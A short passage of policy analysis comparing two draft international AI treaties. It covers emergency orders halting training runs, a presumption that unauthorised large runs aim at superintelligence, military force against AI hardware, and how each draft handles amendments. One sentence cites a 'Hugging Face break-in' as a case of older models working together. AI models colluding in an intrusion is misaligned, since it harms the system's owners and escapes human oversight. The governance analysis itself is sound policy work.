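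Under both drafts, an emergency order could put a developer in breach overnight for a run that was lawful when it began, because the articles on emergency changes and training limits contain no exemption for runs already under way. Both drafts also presume that an unauthorised run above the limit aims at superintelligence, and they allow states to respond, as a last resort, with measures that include military attacks on AI hardware. Drafters should add a short grace period in which the developer must pause the run but no state may use force over it.

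If the danger came instead from older models working together, as in the Hugging Face break-in, a new rule would probably need an amendment. Scher and colleagues' draft would let the United States and China adopt the amendment by themselves. Under the website's draft, a council recommendation would start a 90-day wait, during which any party could block the amendment.
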